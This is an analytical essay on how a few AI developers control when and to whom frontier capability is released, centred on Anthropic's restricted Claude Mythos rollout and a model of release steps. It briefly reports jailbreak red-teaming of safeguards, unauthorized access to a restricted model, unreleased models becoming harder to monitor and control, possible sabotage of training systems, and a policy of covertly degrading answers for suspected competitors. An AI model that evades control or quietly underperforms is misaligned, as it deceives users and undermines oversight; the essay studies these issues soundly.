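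Followers can also avoid some of the leaders' expensive trial and error by learning from their models. In distillation, a developer has a strong model answer a large set of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in company accounts, reasoning that a firm learning from the frontier should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its research compute on the final training run. MiniMax fit the pattern but Z.ai did not, and with only three companies to compare, Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive. Distillation requires access to the model being copied, so a restricted release slows imitators as well as attackers, and competitors can't distill a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house.

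Followers may lag further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, compared with an average of about four months in overall capability.

### Price wars and changes of leader

AI developers do compete on price. By September 2024, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. This benefits customers and prevents monopoly profits, but it doesn't necessarily keep the market open. In the illustrative case, a price of $2 would cover only the running costs, so every developer would lose its full $5 billion. Only those with other income or patient investors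 could continue.

In the early 2000s, many firms entered digital platform markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors could raise their prices. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market for AI models could "tip" toward one or a few firms in the same way, though less strongly, because a ChatGPT user gains little when others join.

The leading firms overtake one another, but this competition has little effect on how many firms are able to lead. In 2024 OpenAI released an update within a week of losing first place to Google DeepMind. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead commercially but said its lead might be "fleeting", given Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

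xAI is the best evidence that outsiders can join them. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model was in the top three 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra took this to show that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. But xAI has not kept that position, which weakens the example. Grok is now behind the three leaders, and xAI's owner rents some of its computing capacity to two of them, Anthropic and Google.

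### Entrants that don't need to make a profit

The fixed-cost argument applies only to developers that have to recover their costs by selling access to their models. Meta gave its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising, and because its first model was too far behind to sell. A government might fund a model for security or prestige. Such entrants can ignore the average-cost formula, but the shortage of chips still limits them.

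Such an entrant is most likely to come from China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so their revenue could not fund research on the leaders' scale. The Chinese state could fund it. Korinek and Vipra mention one Chinese semiconductor fund that was worth $47.5 billion. But money spent on chip factories takes years to become computing power, and Huawei's output is still far below Nvidia's. For now, Chinese developers are strong followers, and they shorten the time any capability stays in few hands by publishing their model weights.

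### How long the concentration could last

The frontier will probably stay in the hands of a few firms for at least the next few years, because the forces that spread capability mostly help other firms match existing models, while the leaders keep their advantage in building the next one. This would change if greater spending stopped producing noticeably better models. The leaders would have nothing new to sell, and followers would catch up in about the time it takes them to match a new model today. There is no sign of that yet, as Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record in November.

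A fall in demand or a loss of investors' confidence could also end the present arrangement, but the effect is harder to predict. A leading developer that couldn't pay for its compute might fail or merge with a cloud company, leaving fewer frontier developers. But the chips it had reserved would return to the market, perhaps cheaply enough for new firms to use them. Competition policy could influence which outcome followed.

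Concentration could also increase until only one developer is left at the frontier. This is likely if AI-assisted research begins to help the leader more than imitation helps everyone else. An early sign would be a lead that lasts well beyond three months and keeps growing. Outsiders who track only public models might notice this late, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it.

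## How firms choose to release, restrict or withhold a model

The argument's second premise is that frontier developers largely decide when new capability becomes available and who gets it. The best evidence is Claude Mythos, a line of models that Anthropic used internally, then shared with selected partners, and then released to the public in restricted form, all within four months in 2026.

### From internal use to open weights

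A developer with a finished model has five main options.

| Option | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer approves | Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026 |
| General access with safeguards | Any customer, but the developer blocks or reroutes some requests | Claude Fable 5 |
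| General access with fewer safeguards | Any customer | Claude Opus 4.6, which had no safeguards that block cyber requests |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | gpt-oss-120b |

Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can reverse a release only while it hosts the model itself. Anthropic did this in June, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks because of a US government order.

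Withdrawing access to a model does not undo what users have already done with it. An attacker still knows about any software flaws the model found, and a competitor keeps any answers it collected for distillation. This is a reason to start with a narrow release, which the developer can widen later. However, the defenders left out must then wait for a tool that could have found flaws in their software.

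Internal use is reversible only while the weights stay secure. A thief who copies the file has, in effect, received a private open-weight release.

### Safety frameworks as decision rules

Many developers have published a safety framework, which sets out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

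Zhang describes the frameworks as if-then commitments. The developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, defines the level of capability at which that danger becomes serious, and tests each new model against that level. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's framework has two such levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

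A threshold therefore usually rules out some release options until the safeguards are ready, and the developer chooses among the rest. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. In its policy, for example, Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if the company can't mitigate the risk.

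These rules leave a lot to the company's judgement. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it decides what is sufficient. All twelve policies also allow companies to update their rules. Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the same day it made Mythos Preview available to its staff. Zhang notes that nobody yet knows whether such commitments would hold under pressure.

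Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its main reason for withholding the model was cybersecurity, which it covered in a separate section. Even so, Mythos is often taken as proof that the frameworks work, and Zhang cites it as a case where a developer withheld a model because it crossed a high threshold.

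Anthropic thus made its best-known decision to withhold a model even though its own policy would have allowed a general release. That restraint is reassuring, but the policy also leaves the company free to decide differently next time. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, did slow the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Who decides, and under what pressure

The company that develops a model has the final say over its release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind each threshold and advises on safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic gave government bodies and other external testers access to Mythos Preview before release and considered their results, but it made the decision itself.

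Commercial pressure usually favours release, since a model that only staff can use earns nothing directly. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. A company about to approach investors has an obvious reason to put its best product on sale, though the timing doesn't show that the listing influenced the launch.

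Restricting a model can also make commercial sense. A draft announcement of Mythos that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic might have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to everyone even if it had thought doing so was safe. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell also attracts attention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

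Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives the companies "the best of both worlds", because they can charge approved customers for hacking capabilities while keeping those capabilities from attackers. Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue by restricting Mythos in April. But cost and safety both favoured restriction at the time, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted.

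### Claude Mythos, February to October 2026

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use a model widely, to check that the model would not damage its systems. Internal use began on 24 February. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to a few partners.

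The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The company blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers. The draft described a plan to give defenders a head start, so the leak seems to have changed when people heard about Mythos rather than who could use it.

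On 7 April Anthropic announced the restricted release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get access. Their terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

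Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. Attackers could use the model to exploit flaws in the world's most important software, and defenders needed to start work at once because similar capabilities would soon spread to developers who might be less careful. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but it eventually wanted to offer models of the same class to all users, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

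Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the restricted model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

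Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the episode shows how hard it is to limit a model to approved users. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also thought that China must already have gained access, reasoning that a state could do what a group of hobbyists had done, but he offered no direct evidence.

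Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join the roughly 50 already taking part. The new organisations included operators in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

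Giving more organisations access to a model improves defence but also creates more places where a leak could start. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. Security requirements lower each organisation's risk, but they would have to cut it by about three-quarters to offset the growth from 50 to 200.

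In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the release followed the earlier statement.

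The two statements can be reconciled because Anthropic largely gave up on precise safeguards for Fable 5. On 2 June, it had said that safeguards were difficult to make both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. For Fable 5, it tuned the classifiers that reroute requests so that they also caught many harmless ones, and had them cover most questions about biology and chemistry. It wrote that it did so to release the model "both safely and quickly". The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers would rarely notice them, but biologists and security researchers would run into them often.

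Anthropic had also tested the safeguards against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Outside participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that they could be detected before anyone used them widely.

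In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for customers everywhere and Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, for its Glasswing partners. Customers got the model's general ability at once, 105 days after staff had started using Mythos Preview, but only about 200 organisations had access to its strongest cyber capability.

That group has since grown. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a wider verification programme and $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. On 6 October the company introduced three tiers of access, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test defences by simulating attacks, and allows each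 one up to 75 approved users. The highest tier is for testing systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

### OpenAI's wider access for defenders

OpenAI responded to Glasswing within a week. On 14 April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company's own programme, begun in February, would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests, for users in the highest tiers.

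Anthropic picked organisations by the importance of their software, while OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads as a criticism of Anthropic's Glasswing.

In practice, OpenAI still decided a good deal centrally. It first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By May it had three levels of access, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much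 more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's approach was also less risky at the time, because its models were weaker at hacking. In April, Mythos Preview did best in tests on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and GPT-5.4 also trailed Claude Opus 4.6. When OpenAI later had a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, it too began with a restricted release.

By October, the two companies' approaches had become much more alike. Both offered a safeguarded model to everyone, looser safeguards to people who proved their identity and purpose, and the most permissive access to a small, closely checked group. How much a company restricts a model seems to depend more on the model's age and how dangerous the company thinks it is than on the principles the company announces.

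### Who gets access and who doesn't

When a developer chooses who receives a model first, it also decides who has to wait. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, which called the AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, so they could work with the model while most of their competitors could not. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were partners too. Including them makes sense for defence because so many people rely on their software, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power or chips.

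Access to Mythos was uneven among banks, for example. JPMorganChase was a launch partner. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley began testing the model in April, after the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in financial executives to warn them about it. Many European banks had no access, but Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, still praised Anthropic for limiting the release. A regulator may reasonably want access to a dangerous tool limited, even when banks in its own region lack access.

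In May, the French developer Mistral was building its own model for banks that lacked access to Mythos. Withholding a capability can spread it in this way, because customers who can't buy from the leader become a market for other developers. A second supplier would also decide for itself whom to serve. But Mistral is not among the leading developers, so banks may have to wait some time for a comparable model.

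Anthropic also refused a member of a Chinese think tank who asked for access to Mythos at a conference in Singapore in April. American officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had directed the request, which the Chinese embassy in Washington denied. Few Americans would have wanted a different answer, but a private company was deciding which countries could use a tool with obvious military value. Governments usually make such decisions through export licences.

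The inequality matters less for shared software than for software that an organisation writes itself. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows, a bank in Frankfurt and a hospital in Shanghai both get the repair in their next update. But a flaw in the bank's own payment system stays there until somebody with a comparable tool looks for it. Small organisations may be at a particular disadvantage, because they are less likely to be on a developer's access list and have fewer staff to find flaws by other means.

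Approved users can also lose their access. Anthropic's current terms allow it to narrow or withdraw a participant's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A developer needs some power of this kind so that it can act immediately if it discovers an attacker among its approved users. But a security team that builds its work around the model has no guarantee of keeping access.

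### The case for withholding

The basic case against a general release of Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards is that it would have armed attackers before defenders could respond. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that anyone with a credit card would have gained a supply of unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. He contrasted this with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld as a general precaution and that proved harmless. With Mythos, Anthropic could point to specific flaws the model had already found.

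GPT-2 also shows that developers can overestimate the danger of something new. Even when the danger is uncertain, there is still good reason to delay a release briefly, because the delay postpones the benefits of a harmless model, while releasing a dangerous one can do irreversible damage.

The benefit of withholding a model shrinks as rivals catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which has a Critical cyber rating, only three months later. Withholding therefore gives selected defenders a limited time to work, and it helps little if they don't use that time well.

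Restricting a model to selected organisations leaves everyone else who needs to defend a system without it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing included about 200 organisations in June, at most 0.1% of that number. Restriction was defensible as a way to start with the most widely used software, but the longer it lasted, the more defenders it left without these tools against attackers who might get similar ones elsewhere.

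### The case against private gatekeeping

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to companies making this choice. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but complains that a few companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which research they may pursue. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier".

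Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that let a model give worse answers, without telling users, when they appeared to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. The bad decision concerned Konwinski less than the company's assumption that it had the right to make it. He thinks many leaders of frontier developers are serious people, but that their good intentions are not a system of governance.

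Konwinski also argues that closed development is less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because people outside any one organisation could find mistakes and challenge assumptions, and he thinks AI needs the same scrutiny. He compares AI with the early internet, where engineers chose open protocols that anyone could build on without permission. He suggests that much of the modern software industry might never have appeared if telephone and computing companies had controlled the network.

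The comparison with internet protocols is limited because opening them let people exchange data without giving each user a tool for breaking into everybody else's computers. Outside scrutiny also works best when mistakes are small enough to learn from, but a mistaken release of a powerful hacking tool could do its damage within days. Konwinski's case is much stronger for research access to models in general than for unrestricted access to their most dangerous capabilities.

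Somebody has to choose who receives a restricted release, but it doesn't have to be the company that built the model and profits from selling it. Anthropic made a similar point in April, when it suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the ideal home for large projects like Glasswing. The government's role in reviewing applications for the highest tier is only a small step in that direction, because Anthropic still controls the two lower tiers and the terms of the programme.

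The best argument for letting companies decide how to release their models is that they can act quickly. Anthropic could choose its first partners within weeks of discovering what Mythos could do, because it knew the model and needed nobody's approval. To act as quickly, a public body would have needed legal powers, technical staff and a way to handle confidential information in place before the model existed. This supports letting companies make the first, urgent choices, but it is a weaker reason for them to keep sole control months later.

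### Models that stay inside the company

Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the firms behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use their models internally for months before releasing them. Their example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. OpenAI had the model in the summer of 2025 but did not plan to release it for months.

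For Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between the start of internal use and the Glasswing announcement. Some partners had access before the announcement, so the period of purely internal use was shorter. The length of the gap depends on whether it ends at the first outside use, the first announcement or general release, and companies rarely publish the dates needed to measure any of these.

Developers spend some of the time before release testing models and improving safeguards, which benefits everyone. But they also have a selfish reason to keep a model private, because competitors then can't use it for their own research. Delaney and Acharya expected this temptation to grow as models became better at AI research. So far the leading developers have continued to sell their strong models, probably because they need the revenue to pay for compute. A developer with plenty of money and a model that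 greatly accelerated its research might keep that model private.

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates there (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Researchers said that these models had also become harder to monitor and control.

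Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

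The report can't show what share of staff hold these views, because it is not a survey and people who are worried are more likely to talk to a journalist. Its claim about the capability gap has better support. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

Keeping such a model internal "doesn't make it safe," as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on unreleased models. Internal models may also have access to a developer's code and training systems, where a fault or sabotage could carry over into later models.

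One proposal inside the industry is to keep the strongest models in-house permanently and sell products built on them in fields such as science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits, and attackers would have fewer capabilities to exploit. But outsiders could no longer test the models, and would have to rely on whatever results the companies chose to publish to judge how far ahead of released models they were.

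## How release decisions turn steady progress into sudden steps

The argument's third premise is that new AI capabilities reach the world in steps. A developer's staff may see a model improve from week to week, but everyone else gets the whole improvement on the day of release. The size of that step depends on how fast models improve, how often developers release them and how closely rivals follow.

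### A simple model of release steps

As an illustration, suppose the private frontier rises steadily by g points a year, and a single developer finishes a model every D years and releases it at once. The public frontier stays flat between releases, then rises by everything the developer has gained since the last one:

step = g × D

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. At 15 points a year, a developer that releases a model every six months produces steps of 7.5 points. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, each release nearly triples that length.

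If four equally good developers each release a model every six months and space their releases evenly, the public gets a new best model every six and a half weeks, but each one adds only 1.9 points.

| Who releases | Time between steps | Step in ECI points | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, once a year | 52 weeks | 15 | 8-fold |
| One developer, every six months | 26 weeks | 7.5 | 2.8-fold |
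| Two equal developers in turn | 13 weeks | 3.8 | 1.7-fold |
| Four equal developers in turn | 6.5 weeks | 1.9 | 1.3-fold |

The gains in every row add up to 15 points a year. None of these steps is a capability jump, because each gain is what the trend predicts for the time elapsed. A security team that knew the growth rate and the release dates could plan for the steps, but outsiders rarely know the dates far in advance.

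Assuming even spacing also understates the size of the steps. If the four developers each released at a random point in their six-month cycle, the largest step in each cycle would average about 3.9 points, twice the evenly spaced figure. Real releases do bunch together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and in November 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models within ten days.

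### Delays and skipped releases

If a developer holds every finished model for two months, each step comes later but is no larger. Releases still come six months apart and add 7.5 points each, but the public frontier is 2.5 points lower on average. The step grows only if the developer keeps improving the model during the wait, or waits so long that it finishes a better model and never releases the older one.

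When a developer skips a release, the next public step is twice as large. With a single developer, the public would wait a year and then get 15 points at once. With four developers in rotation, another developer releases six and a half weeks after the skipped date, so the public step grows only from 1.9 to 3.8 points.

Google skipped a release in 2026. It had planned to launch its large Gemini 3.5 Pro model in June, but it discarded internal candidates that did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models, according to a report relayed by Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, arrived on 30 September. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the model 53 points on its Intelligence Index, 23 more than Google's previous large model from seven months earlier. That was a large jump for customers who used only Google's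 large models, but it did not advance the public frontier because GPT-6 Astra already had 53 points.

### Why the size of the lead matters more than the number of firms

A follower that is L months behind has the capability the leader had L months ago. If it releases a model sooner than L months after the leader's last release, that model is weaker than one already on sale. If it releases t months after the leader, and t is greater than L, the public frontier rises by

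gain = g × (t − L) / 12

Suppose the leader releases a model every six months. If a follower two months behind releases in month four, it raises the public frontier by 2.5 points and leaves a 5-point jump for the leader's next release. A follower seven months behind adds nothing, and twenty such followers would add nothing either. But a single rival as advanced as the leader can halve the size of the leader's jumps.

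Developers behind the frontier spread existing capabilities but do little to smooth the arrival of new ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that time was American. The best open-weight models were about four months behind in 2026, so they could take the lead only if all the leading closed developers went more than four months without releasing a better model.

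### Jumps in the underlying technology

The simple model assumes that private capability grows steadily. An unusually large training run or a new training method can make it grow faster, and then even a developer with a regular release schedule produces a capability jump.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are the best example of a sudden step. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136 in September, and o1 scored 142 in December. The top score rose 12 points in six months, compared with the 4 points expected at the earlier rate of 8 points a year.

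Release decisions affected when the public encountered reasoning models. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI saw its first convincing results with these models in mid-2023. It released o1-preview in September 2024, more than a year later. Much of that time presumably went into turning the research into a working product, so the gap doesn't measure how long OpenAI held back a finished model.

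Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further jumps of equal or larger size in the next few years. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Frequent releases can split a gain into smaller steps if it builds gradually during training, but not if it appears all at once in the first model trained with a new method.

### Steps without a new model

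A developer can also raise the public frontier by changing who may use an existing model. Google first offered Argon to selected users. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) then announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Google had finished the model at least two weeks before the public got it.

Changing safeguards could produce a much larger step. If Anthropic stopped rerouting cybersecurity requests from Claude Fable 5.2 to an older model, every Fable user would gain most of Mythos 5.2's cyber capability in one day, while Fable's general score would hardly change. The longer a safeguard stays in place while the models behind it improve, the more capability users gain when the firm removes it. The step is smaller once rivals offer the same capability without the safeguard.

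Firms can also withdraw access and later restore it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June, then restored it to customers all at once. The public lost little general capability during the suspension because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro remained available. Epoch AI scored that model at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0.

### The record since GPT-4

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models held the lead between the release of Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, close to the six and a half weeks in the case with four developers.

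A long wait doesn't always bring a large step, as the end of GPT-4's lead shows. At 8 points a year, 352 days of progress should have added 7.7 points, but Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic needed most of the year to catch up. The gain is uncertain because the confidence interval for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide.

More recent scores allow a better test. Epoch AI's table shows these records between August 2025 and April 2026:

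| Date | New leader | ECI | Gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | | |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 2.9 | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 1.3 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 1.1 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 2.1 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 3.4 | 49 |

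The top score rose at a rate of 16 points a year, in six steps that averaged 1.9 points and came about six weeks apart. The simple model predicts these averages almost exactly, but it predicts individual steps poorly. For example, the smallest gain came after the longest wait, 61 days. Some of this mismatch is noise, because each score is uncertain by several points and Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record.

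Releases became even more frequent in late 2026, but many didn't advance the frontier. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and the new model still scored a point below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Google released four models in seven weeks, and only one set a record. Argon only matched Astra. Carbon took first place on 28 October, 9 points above Argon, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that only selected users could try it at launch. Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model, scored 54 to Carbon's 60 in a Google comparison that Willison reproduced. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that the fourth model, Neon, scored 61 and ranked third.

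### Whether frequent releases make the steps harmless

These figures support an objection to premise 3, that progress is already close to gradual if a new leader arrives every few weeks and adds two points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes recent changes in the lead as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The objection is largely correct for general capability between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

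It is weaker for particular capabilities. Epoch AI points out that on some benchmarks a small ECI gain changes the score a lot. With a made-up slope of 0.5 in the ECI formula, a 1.9-point gain can raise a model's benchmark score from 38% to 62%. If the benchmark measures attacks on well-defended software, a modest general improvement could turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. For example, GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's fresh cyber test, although the two tied on the Intelligence Index.

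Small steps also add up for anyone who doesn't adjust to each one. A hospital that revises its security plan once a year faces about 15 points of progress between revisions, whether it came in one release or eight. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, despite the models released in between.

Faster progress can also cancel the effect of shorter release intervals. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, nearly 13 points above April's record. That is a rate of about 23 points a year, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight gap, 8 points or four months, suggests a similar rate of 24 points a year. At 23 points a year, four developers releasing in rotation, each on a six-month cycle, would produce steps of 2.9 points, while a single developer on the same cycle would produce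 steps of 11.5.

The small steps also depend on choices the developers can change. If two of the three leaders kept their best models for internal use, the steps would soon get larger, and nobody outside the companies could prevent it.

### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release capability gradually. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand new systems, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. Under its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases successive models, learns from how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next one.

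OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases release decisions on a view of how AI progresses. If progress came in one sudden leap, developers would have to practice for it by treating today's systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI gives this as its reason for withholding GPT-2. If progress is continuous, experience with one system is the best preparation for the next. The company may still limit access to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI has developed, when a model's risks outweigh its benefits.

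OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that real use reveals problems that testing misses. But because the use was internal, it is stronger evidence for widening access in stages than for early release to the public.

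Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the approach puts the burden of proof in the wrong place because it favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi objected that OpenAI assumes continuous progress too confidently, given that several discontinuities have already happened. Pachocki's forecast of further jumps lends some internal support to this objection. Such jumps matter because experience with one model is less useful preparation for a very different one.

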